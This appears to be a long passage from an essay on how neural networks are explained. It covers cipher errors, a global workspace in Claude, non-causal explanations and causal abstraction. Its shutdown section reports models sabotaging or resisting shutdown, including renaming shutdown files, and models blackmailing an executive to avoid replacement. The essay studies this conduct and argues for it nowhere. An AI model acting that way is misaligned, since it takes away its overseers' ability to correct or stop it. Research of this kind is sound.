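Suppose a model's reading of the letters favours the right word over a similar one by 20 to 1. If both words are equally common, the model should usually choose the right word. If the wrong word is 100 times as common, the odds become 20 to 100, and the model should choose the wrong word five times as often as the right one.

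The same calculation shows that word frequency would hardly matter to a model that decoded every letter reliably, because the letters would be such strong evidence. So we can predict from the training task which messages will be harder, but to predict how much harder, we also need to know how well the model decodes letters, which depends on its mechanism. In 2024 the same researchers tested OpenAI's o1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. Its accuracy on the cipher was much higher but still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. All these models are old, and the gap may be far smaller in systems that can check their work or run code.

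McCoy's account explains the errors by their history, so it doesn't refute the mechanists. The training text is a cause of what the model learned, so changing the text should change the errors, and researchers could check this by training small models on different texts. But the account does show that an explanation can make risky predictions about a model without describing its insides.

### Self-preservation and shutdown

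Explanations that cite a model's goals are harder to test. In 2025 Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, reported that some language models had sabotaged a shutdown. The models were solving a series of maths problems when they received a message saying that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 frequently disabled the shutdown mechanism, sometimes even when instructed to allow the shutdown. An obvious explanation is that the models were trying to preserve themselves.

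Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested this explanation in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). They suspected that the models had two conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and no clear way to rank them. They ran Gemini 2.5 Pro on a similar task 1,000 times under each of several conditions.

| Condition | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
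| No advance warning of a shutdown | 7% |
| Instructions say to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Instructions say that this takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| As above, and the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted a run as compliant only if Gemini immediately asked for the next problem. The 93% of runs they counted as non-compliant therefore include many in which Gemini just tried to save its work or submit its answers early, without sabotaging the shutdown. But even in the second condition, it sometimes tried to rename the shutdown file or remove the permission to run it.

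If self-preservation were a strong goal, the threat of replacement should have brought some resistance back. It didn't, although 1,000 compliant runs are still compatible with a resistance rate of up to about 0.3%. The researchers had revised their instructions after Gemini misunderstood them, so Gemini's perfect score partly reflects this tuning. The same wording also worked on o3 and o4-mini in 500 runs each, which is more impressive.

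Gemini's written reasoning supported the same conclusion. In the second condition, 89% of the runs that didn't comply included some speculation that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. The changes in behaviour are better evidence, because a model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced it, as Claude's and R1's did with the hints.

Palisade's follow-up had found that clearer instructions reduced resistance without eliminating it. Google DeepMind's researchers tried Palisade's wording and agreed it worked less well than theirs. Palisade's researchers have said that they never attributed the resistance to a survival drive, and that a drive to complete tasks explains much of it. They also point out that someone who searches long enough can probably find a prompt that removes almost any behaviour, so finding one doesn't tell us how the model will act under other prompts.

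The two explanations in this dispute, "it wanted to survive" and "it wanted to finish the problems", both cite a goal without describing anything inside the models. The second did better because it implied that resistance would stop once the problems were done.

In the comments on *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, one of the researchers distinguished between a narrow tendency to avoid shutdown because it would interrupt the current task and a general tendency that training might have produced. He thought the results were no evidence of the general one. A critic replied that the distinction mattered less than he thought, because staying switched on helps with almost any goal, and a model that worked this out afresh in every conversation might be nearly as dangerous as one with survival as a lasting goal. The researcher answered that people could control the narrow tendency much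 more easily, by giving instructions about priorities. They largely agreed about what the models had done in this experiment but disagreed about how more capable models would respond to such instructions.

### A global workspace in language models

According to global workspace theory, the brain has many specialised processors that work in parallel and mostly independently. We can talk about a piece of information and reason with it once it enters a shared workspace, which has limited capacity and broadcasts its contents to all the processors. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) claims that something similar has developed in Anthropic's Claude models.

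They looked for activations that would make a model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later. For each layer, they calculated how small changes in its activations affect the final layer's activations at the same token and later ones, and averaged the results over 1,000 prompts:

J = average of ∂(final activations) / ∂(activations at this layer)

Combining J with the model's last step, which turns activations into scores for words, gives a direction for each word. The J-space is the researchers' name for the activations they can build from a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. It accounts for less than 10% of the variation in a layer's activations.

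They then changed its contents. Claude completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. When they replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed to 6, although neither word appeared in the prompt. Such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5, across 50 questions that required an unstated intermediate step.

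Researchers also tested whether the J-space matters more than the other activations that represent the same concept. They asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and tried to change its answer. Swapping only the part of the concept that lay in the J-space put the new word among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the rest, which accounted for about 93% of the variation, did so in 5%.

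Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a shorter account of the work, reports that replacing "France" with "China" changes Claude's answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency. This suggests that all four answers draw on one representation. But the effect was less reliable across all sixteen kinds of question, where Gurnee and colleagues got the expected answer in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap.

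Not every task depended on the J-space. After the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French", Claude said a Spanish passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as an author in that language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Removing the most active J-space directions throughout a band of layers barely changed Claude's multiple-choice answers and judgements of sentiment, but it reduced performance on multi-step reasoning to near zero and made Claude much worse at decoding a simple cipher like the one McCoy's group had used.

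Someone could describe all of these results without mentioning a workspace, by saying that the directions most closely tied to future words also carry intermediate steps in reasoning, and that the model can often do routine tasks without them. This plainer claim also accounts for one of the paper's most surprising predictions. The researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted it, and removing the directions that training had added undid most of the improvement. We can predict this by assuming only that a model reasons with the same representations it uses to report its thoughts.

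The workspace label is useful where it suggests something that the plainer claim doesn't. In the brain, one interpretation of an ambiguous stimulus suddenly becomes dominant and the rest fade, which workspace theory calls ignition. To look for this in a model, Gurnee and colleagues fed it mixtures of two country names. In early layers, the activations changed gradually with the mixture. From about 38% of the way through the network, they switched sharply from one country to the other. The theory predicts this switch, but a network might also switch because it has to settle on one country before it can look up facts about it.

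Dehaene and Naccache, two of the theory's developers, proposed further tests with colleagues in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). The tests adapt experiments that show when people need conscious access to information. In one, a sequence that starts with "violin" always ends with "river", with a varying number of words in between. Preliminary results indicate that removing the J-space makes it harder to predict the last word when the gap is long, but not when the two words are adjacent. The theory gave the researchers a specific reason to try this experiment, which could easily have failed.

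Elsewhere, Dehaene and colleagues adapt the theory to fit the results. People can hold only three or four items in working memory, while the J-space seems to contain about 25 words at a time. They suggest that many of these words are aspects of the same idea, and a later analysis reduced them to about six ideas across the layers. That may well be right, but the number gives the theory little support, because the theory could have accommodated either 25 or six. Dehaene and colleagues also suggest that a model's successive layers might serve the same function as the brain's feedback loops, which a single pass through a transformer lacks.

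The label also implies things that nobody has shown. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they have no evidence of separate, specialised processors for the workspace to connect. In the same commentary, Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long add that the method selects directions with large effects on later output, so it may be unsurprising that these directions influence many parts of the network, and each could do so through a different mechanism. They still find it significant that the same directions take part in both reporting and reasoning. Neel Nanda replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model.

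Gurnee and colleagues suggest that we could define automatic processing in a language model as processing that doesn't need the J-space. The claim that flexible thinking uses the J-space while automatic processing bypasses it would then be true by definition. To keep the claim testable, researchers have to decide which tasks are automatic before they remove any of the J-space.

### What a functional account rules out

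A functional account may be more useful than a full description of the mechanism, even if it predicts less. McCoy's account gives no figure for any particular message, but we can use it to identify which messages to worry about, and it could apply to models whose weights nobody outside the company has seen. It works as a summary because it clearly predicts the direction of the errors and we know roughly where it should fail, which is in models that decode reliably.

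"Global workspace" is closer to a sketch. Researchers can use it to decide what to look for next, such as how information gets into the workspace and which parts of the network read it, and it will become a better explanation if they find these things. Until then, "broadcast" is a filler term. If researchers find no common mechanism, the plainer claim about directions and future words would still hold, and they would do better to drop the label.

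Self-preservation can explain any outcome if nobody specifies how strong the drive is. If a model resists shutdown, the explanation is that it was preserving itself, and if it complies, that it cared more about its instructions. No result contradicts such an explanation, but a correct prediction from a more definite explanation is stronger evidence for that explanation. Suppose a drive of unknown strength makes every number of compliant runs from 0 to 1,000 equally likely. The observed result, 1,000 compliant runs, then has a probability of 1 in 1,001. If clearly instructed models instead resist once in 1,000 runs on average, the same result has a probability of 37%, so it favours this second account by about 370 to 1.

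A supporter of the self-preservation explanation could reply that clear instructions always override the drive. That would fit the result, but the drive would then make no difference to what Gemini did under those instructions, and the supporter would have to say where else it should appear. A commenter on *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* pointed to an earlier Anthropic experiment, in which most models blackmailed an executive to avoid replacement even when they had been given no goal and their successor would have had the same priorities. Unfinished work can't easily explain that, though Anthropic couldn't tell how much of the blackmail was due to a desire to survive and how much to bad reasoning or a suspicion that the scenario was a test.

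## Non-causal explanations

Someone who explains a model's behaviour by its goals can change its instructions and see whether the behaviour changes. But some explanations cite facts that nobody could change. A mother can't share 23 strawberries equally among her three children without cutting any, because 23 isn't divisible by 3, and no experiment could change that. Philosophers call an explanation non-causal when it relies on mathematical, structural or optimality facts instead of causes.

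### Mathematical necessity

Lange (2013) uses the strawberry example in *What Makes a Scientific Explanation Distinctively Mathematical?* to argue against the view that every scientific explanation describes causes. He accepts that the numbers of strawberries and children are causes of the mother's failure to divide them evenly, since she would have succeeded with 24 strawberries. But he thinks the explanation works by showing that success was impossible in a stronger sense than any law of nature could make it, since she would still fail if the laws of physics were different.

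Lange also discusses the bridges of Königsberg. In 1735 the town had seven bridges joining four pieces of land, and the mathematician Leonhard Euler showed why nobody had managed to walk across every bridge exactly once. Each time walkers pass through a piece of land, they arrive by one bridge and leave by another, so a piece of land with an odd number of bridges must be where the walk starts or ends. A walk has only two ends, but one piece of land had five bridges and the other three had three each, so the walk was impossible.

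This explanation predicts that nobody will complete the walk, however many routes they try. It also shows that adding an eighth bridge between any two pieces of land would make the walk possible, because both would then have an even number of bridges, leaving only two with an odd number. If someone had completed the walk in 1735, we would conclude that the map was wrong or that they had crossed the river without using a bridge. The theorem can't fail, so the explanation could only be wrong about whether the town fits it.

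Biologists have proposed that some cicadas emerge every 13 or 17 years because prime-numbered cycles help them avoid predators with cycles of their own. A predator that is common every four years would meet 12-year cicadas every time they emerged, but 13-year cicadas only once in 52 years. Some philosophers count this as a mathematical explanation of the cicadas' cycles. Lange disagrees, because the proposal describes natural selection, which is a causal process. In his view, mathematics alone explains only the narrower fact that prime cycles overlap less with those of such predators. That fact would still be true if biologists discovered that no periodic predator ever hunted cicadas, even though their proposal would be false.

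### Equilibria and minimal models

In 1983 Elliott Sober argued that we can explain why a population ends up in a certain state without tracing how it got there. His example was R. A. Fisher's account of why many species have about as many males as females. Suppose 100 males and 200 females have 600 offspring. Every offspring has one father and one mother, so males average six offspring and females three. Parents who tend to have sons will therefore have more grandchildren, and the tendency will spread until the numbers are equal. If males are in the majority, parents who tend to have daughters will have more grandchildren, so the population moves towards equal numbers whatever ratio it starts with.

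This account lets us predict that a disturbed ratio will recover, but not work out what the ratio was ten generations ago. It also predicts exceptions. Fisher assumed that sons compete for mates with the whole population. In 1967 W. D. Hamilton pointed out that in some wasps brothers compete mainly with each other, so a mother does better with only a few sons, and those species do have far more females than males. An even ratio there would have counted against the reasoning. However, by the standard Lange applies to cicadas, Fisher's account is causal because it describes selection, although it covers many possible histories at once.

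Robert Batterman and Collin Rice make a stronger claim in *Minimal Model Explanations* (2014). One of their examples is a computer model of a fluid in which particles hop between the points of a triangular grid. When particles collide they change direction, but their number and total momentum stay the same. Real molecules don't behave like this, but when we average over many particles, the model fluid flows through a channel just as water does, fastest in the middle and slower towards the walls.

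Batterman and Rice think that citing the features the model shares with water, such as conserving momentum, leaves out the most important part of the explanation, which is why water's other features don't matter to the flow. To explain this, they use mathematical methods from physics that show how differences in small-scale detail disappear at larger scales. A critic could reply that the shared features still explain the flow, and that the mathematics only confirms that we've found them all.

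Either way, the account predicts which changes matter. Physicists had earlier tried a similar model on a square grid, but its fluid didn't flow like water because the grid favours some directions too strongly. Symmetry is therefore one of the features the model needs. If changing a supposedly irrelevant detail, such as the exact collision rule, also spoiled the flow, the explanation would be wrong.

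### Efficient coding in the brain

Mazviita Chirimuuta argues in *Explanation in Computational Neuroscience* (2018) that neuroscientists explain some features of the brain in a similar way. Many cells in the primary visual cortex respond to stripes or edges at a particular place and angle. If we map how light at each point affects such a cell, we get a few stripes that fade out towards the sides, a pattern that a formula called a Gabor function describes well. One explanation for this pattern is that no cell can be precise about both the position of some stripes and how closely spaced they are:

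Δx × Δf ≥ 1/(4π)

Here Δx is the uncertainty about position and Δf is the uncertainty about the number of stripes per degree of the visual field. The right side is about 0.08, so a cell that locates stripes to within 0.2 degrees can't determine their number per degree to better than 0.4. Gabor functions reach this limit, so they lose as little information as possible.

Chirimuuta thinks this explains why the cells compute what they do, although it doesn't describe synapses or other parts. We can use it to say how the cells would differ if animals needed to know only position, or only spacing. It doesn't meet Kaplan and Craver's requirement that a model's variables correspond to parts of a mechanism, but she denies that every good explanation in neuroscience must meet it.

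Mechanists could answer much as Lange does about cicadas. Mathematics explains why Gabor functions are efficient, but evolution and learning explain why animals have them. That seems right, but the efficiency argument may still be more informative than any single history. It predicts that other systems with the same needs will develop similar filters, and networks trained to recognise photographs usually develop striped filters in their first layer. The argument can also go wrong. Dario Ringach reported in 2002 that monkeys have many cells with broader, more blob-like fields than leading efficient-coding models had produced, so those models were at least based on a wrong assumption about what the cells need to do.

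### What-if questions without interventions

In 2018 Alexander Reutlinger and James Woodward each proposed that causal and non-causal explanations both answer what-if questions. Woodward's original account allowed only questions about what would happen under an intervention. The extended version drops this restriction for non-causal explanations.

Woodward had already used the stability of the planets' orbits as an example. In a space with *n* dimensions, gravity would weaken in proportion to the distance raised to the power *n* − 1. Circular orbits are stable only if that power is less than 3. In our space it is 2, so a planet that gets a small push stays close to its path. In four dimensions it would be 3, and the same push could send the planet into the sun or off into space. Orbital stability therefore depends on the number of dimensions, although nobody can change that number and it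 is hard to say what changing it would mean.

Reutlinger's version has three main requirements. The explanation must be at least approximately true. It must let us infer the explanandum, or at least how probable the explanandum is. And it must support at least one true statement about how the explanandum would have differed if conditions had been different. The second requirement keeps much of Hempel's link between explanation and prediction, so an explanation that predicts nothing fails on this theory even if it is non-causal.

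The theory doesn't usually require us to imagine different mathematics. For Königsberg, we ask what would happen if there were another bridge, and the theorem gives the answer. It is much harder to make sense of a question such as "What if 23 were divisible by 3?" Some philosophers have tried to do so using impossible worlds, but the mother can learn what she needs by asking what would happen with 24 strawberries.

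### Running the explanation backwards

Woodward used interventions to show why the flagpole explains its shadow and not the reverse. *The Directionality of Distinctively Mathematical Explanations* (Craver and Povich, 2017) shows that without interventions, this problem of direction returns. Suppose the mother did share her strawberries equally among her three children. Since 23 isn't divisible by 3, she can't have had 23. This argument uses the same mathematical fact as Lange's, but it doesn't explain why she didn't have 23 strawberries. The reason may be that she picked only 21. Similarly, if somebody crosses every bridge in a town exactly once, we can infer that at most two pieces of land have an odd number of bridges, but the walk doesn't explain why the bridges are laid out that way, since the builders put them there.

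Craver and Povich say that the reversed arguments confuse explaining a fact with giving a reason to believe it. In their view, we can't tell the two apart by mathematics alone, because equations work in both directions. The difference depends on some fact about the world, such as that the children's portions come from the pile. They also show how easily an ordinary explanation can pass for a mathematical one. If the question already includes the pole's height, the sun's angle and the straight path of light, only trigonometry is left to explain the shadow's length.

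In 2018 Lange replied that his examples differ from the reversed ones in what people take the question to be about. When we ask why the mother failed, we already understand her task as sharing 23 strawberries among three children. But a reversed question can include its facts too, as in "Why didn't she have 23 strawberries in the pile that she shared equally?" Povich argues in *Modality and constitution in distinctively mathematical explanations* (2020) that Lange's idea of what people understand to be part of a task is too obscure to exclude such cases. His own theory, in *The Narrow Ontic Counterfactual Account of Distinctively Mathematical Explanation* (2021), uses facts about the world to determine the direction of explanation.

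Other defenders of the what-if theory look for the direction of explanation in the counterfactuals themselves. The numbers of strawberries and children determine whether the mother fails to divide the strawberries evenly, but we can't infer the number of strawberries from her failure, since there could have been 22, 23 or 25. However, this difference disappears once we describe the outcome in more detail. If each of the three children got seven strawberries and two were left over, there must have been 23.

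Adding one strawberry to the pile beforehand changes whether the mother succeeds, but moving strawberries between the children afterwards doesn't change how many she started with. The bridges work the same way. So an experiment on the things a mathematical fact applies to can show which way the explanation runs, even though nobody can change the fact itself. No such experiment is possible for the dimensions of space, so we have to rely on a theory of gravity in which the number of dimensions determines the orbits and the orbits don't affect the number of dimensions.

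### Whether a network is a mathematical object

Buijsman's *Machine Learning models as Mathematics* argues that explanations of neural networks are non-causal too. If so, intervention tests may be the wrong thing to ask for. A trained network computes a function from inputs to outputs, and researchers define and analyse it mathematically. It is also software, which many philosophers regard as an abstract set of instructions that any number of computers can carry out. Abstract objects don't cause anything, so in his view the causes are, strictly speaking, in the computers that run the network and not in the network itself.

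Buijsman still thinks we can explain a network's outputs by answering what-if questions. Changes to a network's input or internal values can meet Woodward's conditions for an intervention if we remove the word "cause" from those conditions. He bases the direction of explanation on the order in which a computer carries out the instructions. Changing an input affects the output, but overwriting the output at the end of a run leaves the input unchanged.

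Buijsman's argument may change what we call the explanation, but the claim about unit 41 in the hotel classifier still has to be tested. When a researcher sets the unit to zero, a program changes a number in a computer's memory, and a different label appears on the screen. This intervention is as causal as one in a biology lab. Buijsman can describe the same experiment as a way to find out about a second function, identical to the classifier except that unit 41 is always zero. The new score is the same under both descriptions, and if the score hadn't changed, that result would count equally against the claim under either one.

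It also fits some of his own examples poorly. A facial recognition system was much less accurate on darker faces because its training data contained few of them, and developers reduced the gap by adding more. The training data explained the gap because changing the data changed the system.

Two computers running the same network can give different answers even when neither malfunctions, although the abstract description predicts that they will give the same one. Computers round numbers, so the order of the additions can affect the result. A typical program calculates (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 as 0.6000000000000001, but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) as 0.6. If two words are almost equally probable, a difference this small could change which one a language model outputs. To explain why the computers gave different answers, we would have to look at how each carried out the calculation.

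Buijsman has a better case when mathematics limits what any network can do. Suppose half of business travellers' reviews are complaints, compared with 20% of holidaymakers' reviews. In both groups, the classifier catches 80% of the complaints and wrongly flags 10% of the other reviews. It will then flag 45% of the business travellers' reviews and 24% of the holidaymakers'. In general,

gap = (share of complaints caught − share of others flagged) × difference in complaint rates

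which here is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. If the two groups complain at different rates, no classifier can flag them equally often and also be equally accurate on complaints and on other reviews in both groups, unless it flags complaints and praise equally often and so is useless. Retraining won't help. If the company measured a gap of 35 points instead of 21, this would show that the classifier's accuracy differs between the groups, and someone would have to explain that in another way, perhaps by looking at the training data.

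### Explaining by what is relevant

*Understanding Deep Learning with Statistical Relevance* (Räz, 2022) uses an older theory by Wesley Salmon. In this theory, a factor is relevant to an outcome if the outcome's probability is different when the factor is present, so birth control pills are irrelevant to whether a man becomes pregnant. To explain an outcome, we divide cases into what Salmon called homogeneous groups, within which no further factor is relevant.

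Suppose four kinds of hotel review are equally common:

| Review says | Probability that it is a complaint |
|---|---|
| "clean" | 10% |
| "not dirty" | 10% |
| "dirty" | 80% |
| "not clean" | 80% |

We can merge the four kinds into two groups without losing anything relevant. Statisticians call a summary of the data sufficient if it keeps all the information about the outcome, and minimal if it keeps no more than it needs to. Recording a review's kind takes two bits and recording its group takes one, but both give the same amount of information about whether the review is a complaint, about 0.4 bits. Räz proves that Salmon's homogeneous groups and minimal sufficient summaries are equivalent.

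This connects Salmon's theory to a proposal about why large networks do well on new data when they have enough parameters to memorise the old. If X is the input, Y the correct answer and T what a layer retains, the information bottleneck method looks for a T that makes

I(X; T) − β × I(T; Y)

as small as possible. I is the number of bits that one variable carries about another, and β is how much we value accuracy compared with brevity. In 2017 Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby reported that networks first store more and more about their inputs during training and then discard what they don't need. They proposed that this later compression prevents overfitting. As Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, points out, the explanation uses the model and its training procedure to account for the function it ends up computing, so it isn't about any single verdict.

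If the proposal is right, networks that don't compress should do worse on new data. In 2018 Andrew Saxe and colleagues tested this and found that compression depended largely on which nonlinear function the network used. Networks using ReLU, a common function that replaces negative values with zero, generally didn't compress but could still do well on new data. This is strong evidence against the proposal as a general explanation, but it doesn't affect Räz's proof, which is about what an ideal summary would be.

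Statistical relevance also can't replace an intervention when two factors always occur together. For example, units 41 and 12 in the altered classifier divide the reviews into the same groups, but only unit 12 affects the score.

### Shapes and connections in networks

Some researchers try to explain a network by its topology, meaning how its units connect or what overall shape its data have, without describing what each part does. *Topological explanations of deep neural networks* (Rabiza, 2026) defends this approach with a schema from the philosopher Daniel Kostić. Under this schema, a topological property explains an empirical one only if the empirical property would have been different had the topological one been different. The topological property must also answer the question someone is asking.

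Chris Olah gives the clearest example. Suppose a network has to separate numbers between −1/3 and 1/3 from those in two outer ranges, −1 to −2/3 and 2/3 to 1. If it has one hidden unit whose activation always rises as the input rises, the middle range stays in the middle, and no single cut-off separates it from both outer ranges. With two units, one can switch on above −1/2 and the other above 1/2. An input is then in the middle range if the first unit is on and the second is off.

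We can tell without an experiment that one such unit must fail, however long we train it. But the explanation depends on the kind of unit. A unit that squared its input would give at most 1/9 for the middle range and at least 4/9 for the outer ones, so it could do the job alone. If a network with one hidden unit succeeded, we should check its activation function before doubting the mathematics. We could also easily run an experiment by adding a unit and retraining the network.

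The evidence is weaker for larger networks. In 2019 Julian Stier and Michael Granitzer trained 10,000 networks with randomly generated connections to recognise handwritten digits. A unit's eccentricity is the number of connections on the shortest route to the unit farthest from it. Networks whose units varied more in eccentricity tended to be more accurate. Rabiza suggests that a mixture of short and long routes helps because signals travel easily along short routes, while long ones allow more processing. This is plausible, but the networks had from 97 to 4,365 connections, so size may have affected both the variation in eccentricity and the accuracy. A better test would rewire networks without changing the number of units or connections, and then retrain them. If accuracy stayed the same when eccentricity varied less, the explanation would fail.

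Rickard Gabrielsson and Gunnar Carlsson did intervene, after finding that the filters in the first layer of image networks often form a loop, in which each filter detects edges at a slightly different angle from the next. They trained networks on handwritten digits with the first layer fixed to an ideal loop, fixed to random filters, or free to learn. The networks with the loop did best when tested on photographs of house numbers. This is good evidence that those filters help, but it's less clear that the loop itself does, because the filters were also good edge detectors. Researchers could separate the two by testing edge detectors that cover only some of the angles and so don't form a closed loop.

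Rabiza calls most of the cases candidate explanations, because researchers have shown only that a topological property correlates with good performance. He also warns that changing such a property usually changes others. This makes a single experiment harder to interpret, but researchers can change the property in several ways and see whether the effect remains.

### What replaces the intervention test

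When nobody can intervene, Rabiza would accept simulations, several lines of evidence that agree, or a mathematical argument, but these aren't equally good. Euler's argument covers every possible route, so we can use it to work out what would happen with an eighth bridge more reliably than a builder could by experiment. A correlation with a plausible story attached is much weaker evidence, since people can find a plausible story for most correlations.

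Someone who offers a non-causal explanation should be able to say how the thing being explained would differ under other conditions, and give a reason to believe this that goes beyond the observed pattern. They also need evidence that the mathematics applies, which means checking the map of the town or the activation function of the hidden unit, and a fact outside the equations that determines what explains what. Researchers who study neural networks can usually get all of this by experiment. They can't change a theorem, but they can change the units, connections and training data, so they can rarely excuse missing evidence by claiming that intervention is impossible.

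All of these explanations still make predictions, although several leave out detail. Fisher's account omits the path to an even sex ratio, and the model fluid omits the molecules, but we can use both to predict what should happen when somebody changes the conditions. Research on neural networks often finds measurements that predict behavior without showing what an intervention would do. In 2020 Ciprian Corneanu and colleagues measured how strongly the activations of a network's units were correlated, treated strongly correlated units as close together, and looked for lasting holes in the resulting shape. They could use the holes to estimate the network's accuracy on new images to within 4.6% to 8.45%, without testing it on any. Nobody has shown that changing the holes would change the accuracy, so for now they may only indicate accuracy without affecting it.

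## Testing a claimed algorithm inside a network

Switching off a single unit, a form of ablation, is easier than changing the overall shape of a network's activations. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, call ablation the simplest kind of intervention. Early researchers who disabled units at random found that performance tended to decline gradually, as it does in damaged brains. A drop in performance shows that a unit contributes something, but not what it contributes. To test a claim about a whole algorithm, researchers need interventions whose results they can predict from the algorithm.

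### Comparing two pairs

Geiger and colleagues use a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. Someone sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. An obvious algorithm has three steps:

1. Check whether the objects in the first pair match.
2. Check whether the objects in the second pair match.
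3. Answer "yes" if the two checks gave the same result, and "no" otherwise.

A network could solve the task in some other way, such as by memorising every answer. Geiger and colleagues describe a small handmade network that does follow the algorithm. It has four inputs, each 0 or 1, and its first hidden layer has four units:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

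ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so units 1 and 2 are both zero if the first pair matches, and one of them is 1 if it doesn't. Units 3 and 4 do the same for the second pair. If we write *a* for h₁ + h₂ and *b* for h₃ + h₄, the remaining layers compute

y = ReLU(|a − b| − 0.99a − 0.99b)

An output of zero means "yes" and anything higher means "no". On the input (1, 1, 0, 1), *a* is 0 and *b* is 1, so the output is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, which means "no".

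The terms with 0.99 matter only if the inputs can be numbers other than 0 and 1. If one pair differs by 1 and the other by 3, the answer should still be "yes", but |a − b| alone would give 2. Subtracting 0.99 × 4 makes the total negative, which ReLU turns into zero.

### Matching interventions

Suppose we claim that units 3 and 4 hold the result of checking the second pair. We can test this with an interchange intervention, which combines activation patching with a matching change to the algorithm:

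1. Run the network on a base input, (1, 1, 0, 1). The four units have the values 0, 0, 0 and 1, and the output is 0.01, or "no".
2. Run it on a source input, (0, 0, 1, 1), whose second pair matches. Units 3 and 4 are now both zero.
3. Run the base input again with units 3 and 4 fixed at their values from the source. The output is 0, or "yes".
4. Make the same change to the algorithm by keeping the base's result for the first pair (match) and taking the source's result for the second (match). The algorithm's answer is also "yes".

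The algorithm, H, is a causal abstraction of the network, L, if the two agree in this way for every intervention on the network that has a counterpart in the algorithm:

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here *i* is an intervention on the network and ω(i) is the matching intervention on the algorithm. Run gives the values of all the variables after the intervention, and τ translates the network's values into the algorithm's. The equation means that we get the same result whether we intervene on the network and translate the outcome, or translate the intervention and carry it out on the algorithm.

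*Causal Abstraction* (2023) breaks this kind of translation into three operations. First, we drop the variables that have no counterpart in the algorithm, here the second hidden layer. Second, we merge units that belong together, such as units 3 and 4. Third, we merge values that mean the same thing, so (0, 1) and (1, 0) both become "differ" and (0, 0) becomes "match". No input ever sets units 3 and 4 to (1, 1), so we don't need to assign that pair a value. If two inputs produce the same activations but the algorithm needs different values for them, the translation fails, and the algorithm isn't an abstraction of the network under the proposed matching of parts.

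Trained networks rarely satisfy the equation perfectly, so researchers usually report interchange-intervention accuracy:

accuracy = interventions after which the two outputs agree ÷ interventions tried

With 16 possible base inputs and 16 possible sources, there are 256 ways to patch units 3 and 4 in the handmade network, and the network's output matches the algorithm's in all of them. If we had claimed that unit 3 alone holds the result, the outputs would match in only 176 cases, or 69%. In the example above, unit 3 is already zero on the base input, so patching it changes nothing and the network still outputs "no" when the algorithm outputs "yes".

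The 69% is also less impressive than it looks, because a patch that never changed anything would score 50%. For half of the sources, the second pair gives the same result as it does in the base, so the algorithm's answer doesn't change. If researchers used the same input as base and source, they would only be measuring ordinary accuracy, and any network that solves the task would score 100%, whatever method it used.

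The equation covers every variable, but interchange-intervention accuracy compares only the final outputs. A perfect score therefore doesn't guarantee a valid abstraction, as Erik, a researcher, points out in an Alignment Forum post comparing several of these methods. If a network always outputs "yes", any algorithm that always outputs "yes" will pass, even if its intermediate steps are invented. Researchers also need to patch several variables at once. Suppose a network has five copies of one computation and outputs the majority's answer. Patching a single copy never changes the output, so an algorithm that assigns different, invented roles to the copies can pass every test that patches only one copy but fail when researchers patch several together.

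### Variables spread over many neurons

When researchers trained networks on the task with two pairs, they couldn't find sets of neurons that held the results of the algorithm's steps. Geiger and colleagues report that rotating the activations of a hidden layer was enough to reveal these results. A rotation describes the same activations along tilted axes, much as we could give a position in a city by distance along the streets instead of distance north and east.

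*Causal Abstraction* has a small example in which a model outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. Its two hidden units contain the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

y₁ = 0.94x₁ + 0.34x₂

y₂ = −0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The last step undoes the rotation, adds the two numbers and outputs 1 if the sum is 2. Suppose the base input is (0, 1) and we want to replace its first number with the 1 from the source input (1, 0). The algorithm should then output 1, because both numbers are now 1.

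If we patch only y₁, the hidden units become 0.94 and 0.94. The last step computes a sum of about 1.77 from these, so the output is 0 and the test fails. If we undo the rotation before patching, the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 0), and replacing the base's first number with the source's gives (1, 1). Rotating this back gives hidden values of 1.28 and 0.60, the sum is 2, and the output is 1. The model has a separate variable for the first input, but it is spread across both hidden units.

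For a larger network, researchers write the rotated activations as *z* = *Qh*, where *h* is the original list of activations and *Q* is a rotation matrix. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) divides *z* into a part for a count, a part for the phase of the task and a part for everything else. Researchers can then replace only the count with the count from another input and rotate the list back.

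Nobody knows the right rotation in advance. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) describes a way to learn it, called distributed alignment search:

1. Choose a layer, decide how many dimensions each of the algorithm's variables should get, and start with an arbitrary rotation.
2. Rotate the activations from a base and a source input, swap the dimensions for one variable, rotate the result back and let the network finish.
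3. Measure how far the network's output is from the output the algorithm gives after the matching swap.
4. Adjust the rotation slightly to reduce this difference, without changing the network's weights, and repeat with other inputs.
5. Measure interchange-intervention accuracy on new pairs of inputs.

In earlier methods, researchers tried hand-picked sets of neurons one after another. With the new method, they still had to guess how many dimensions a variable needs. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), which studied the language model Alpaca, removed the guess by also learning, for each dimension, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of it to swap.

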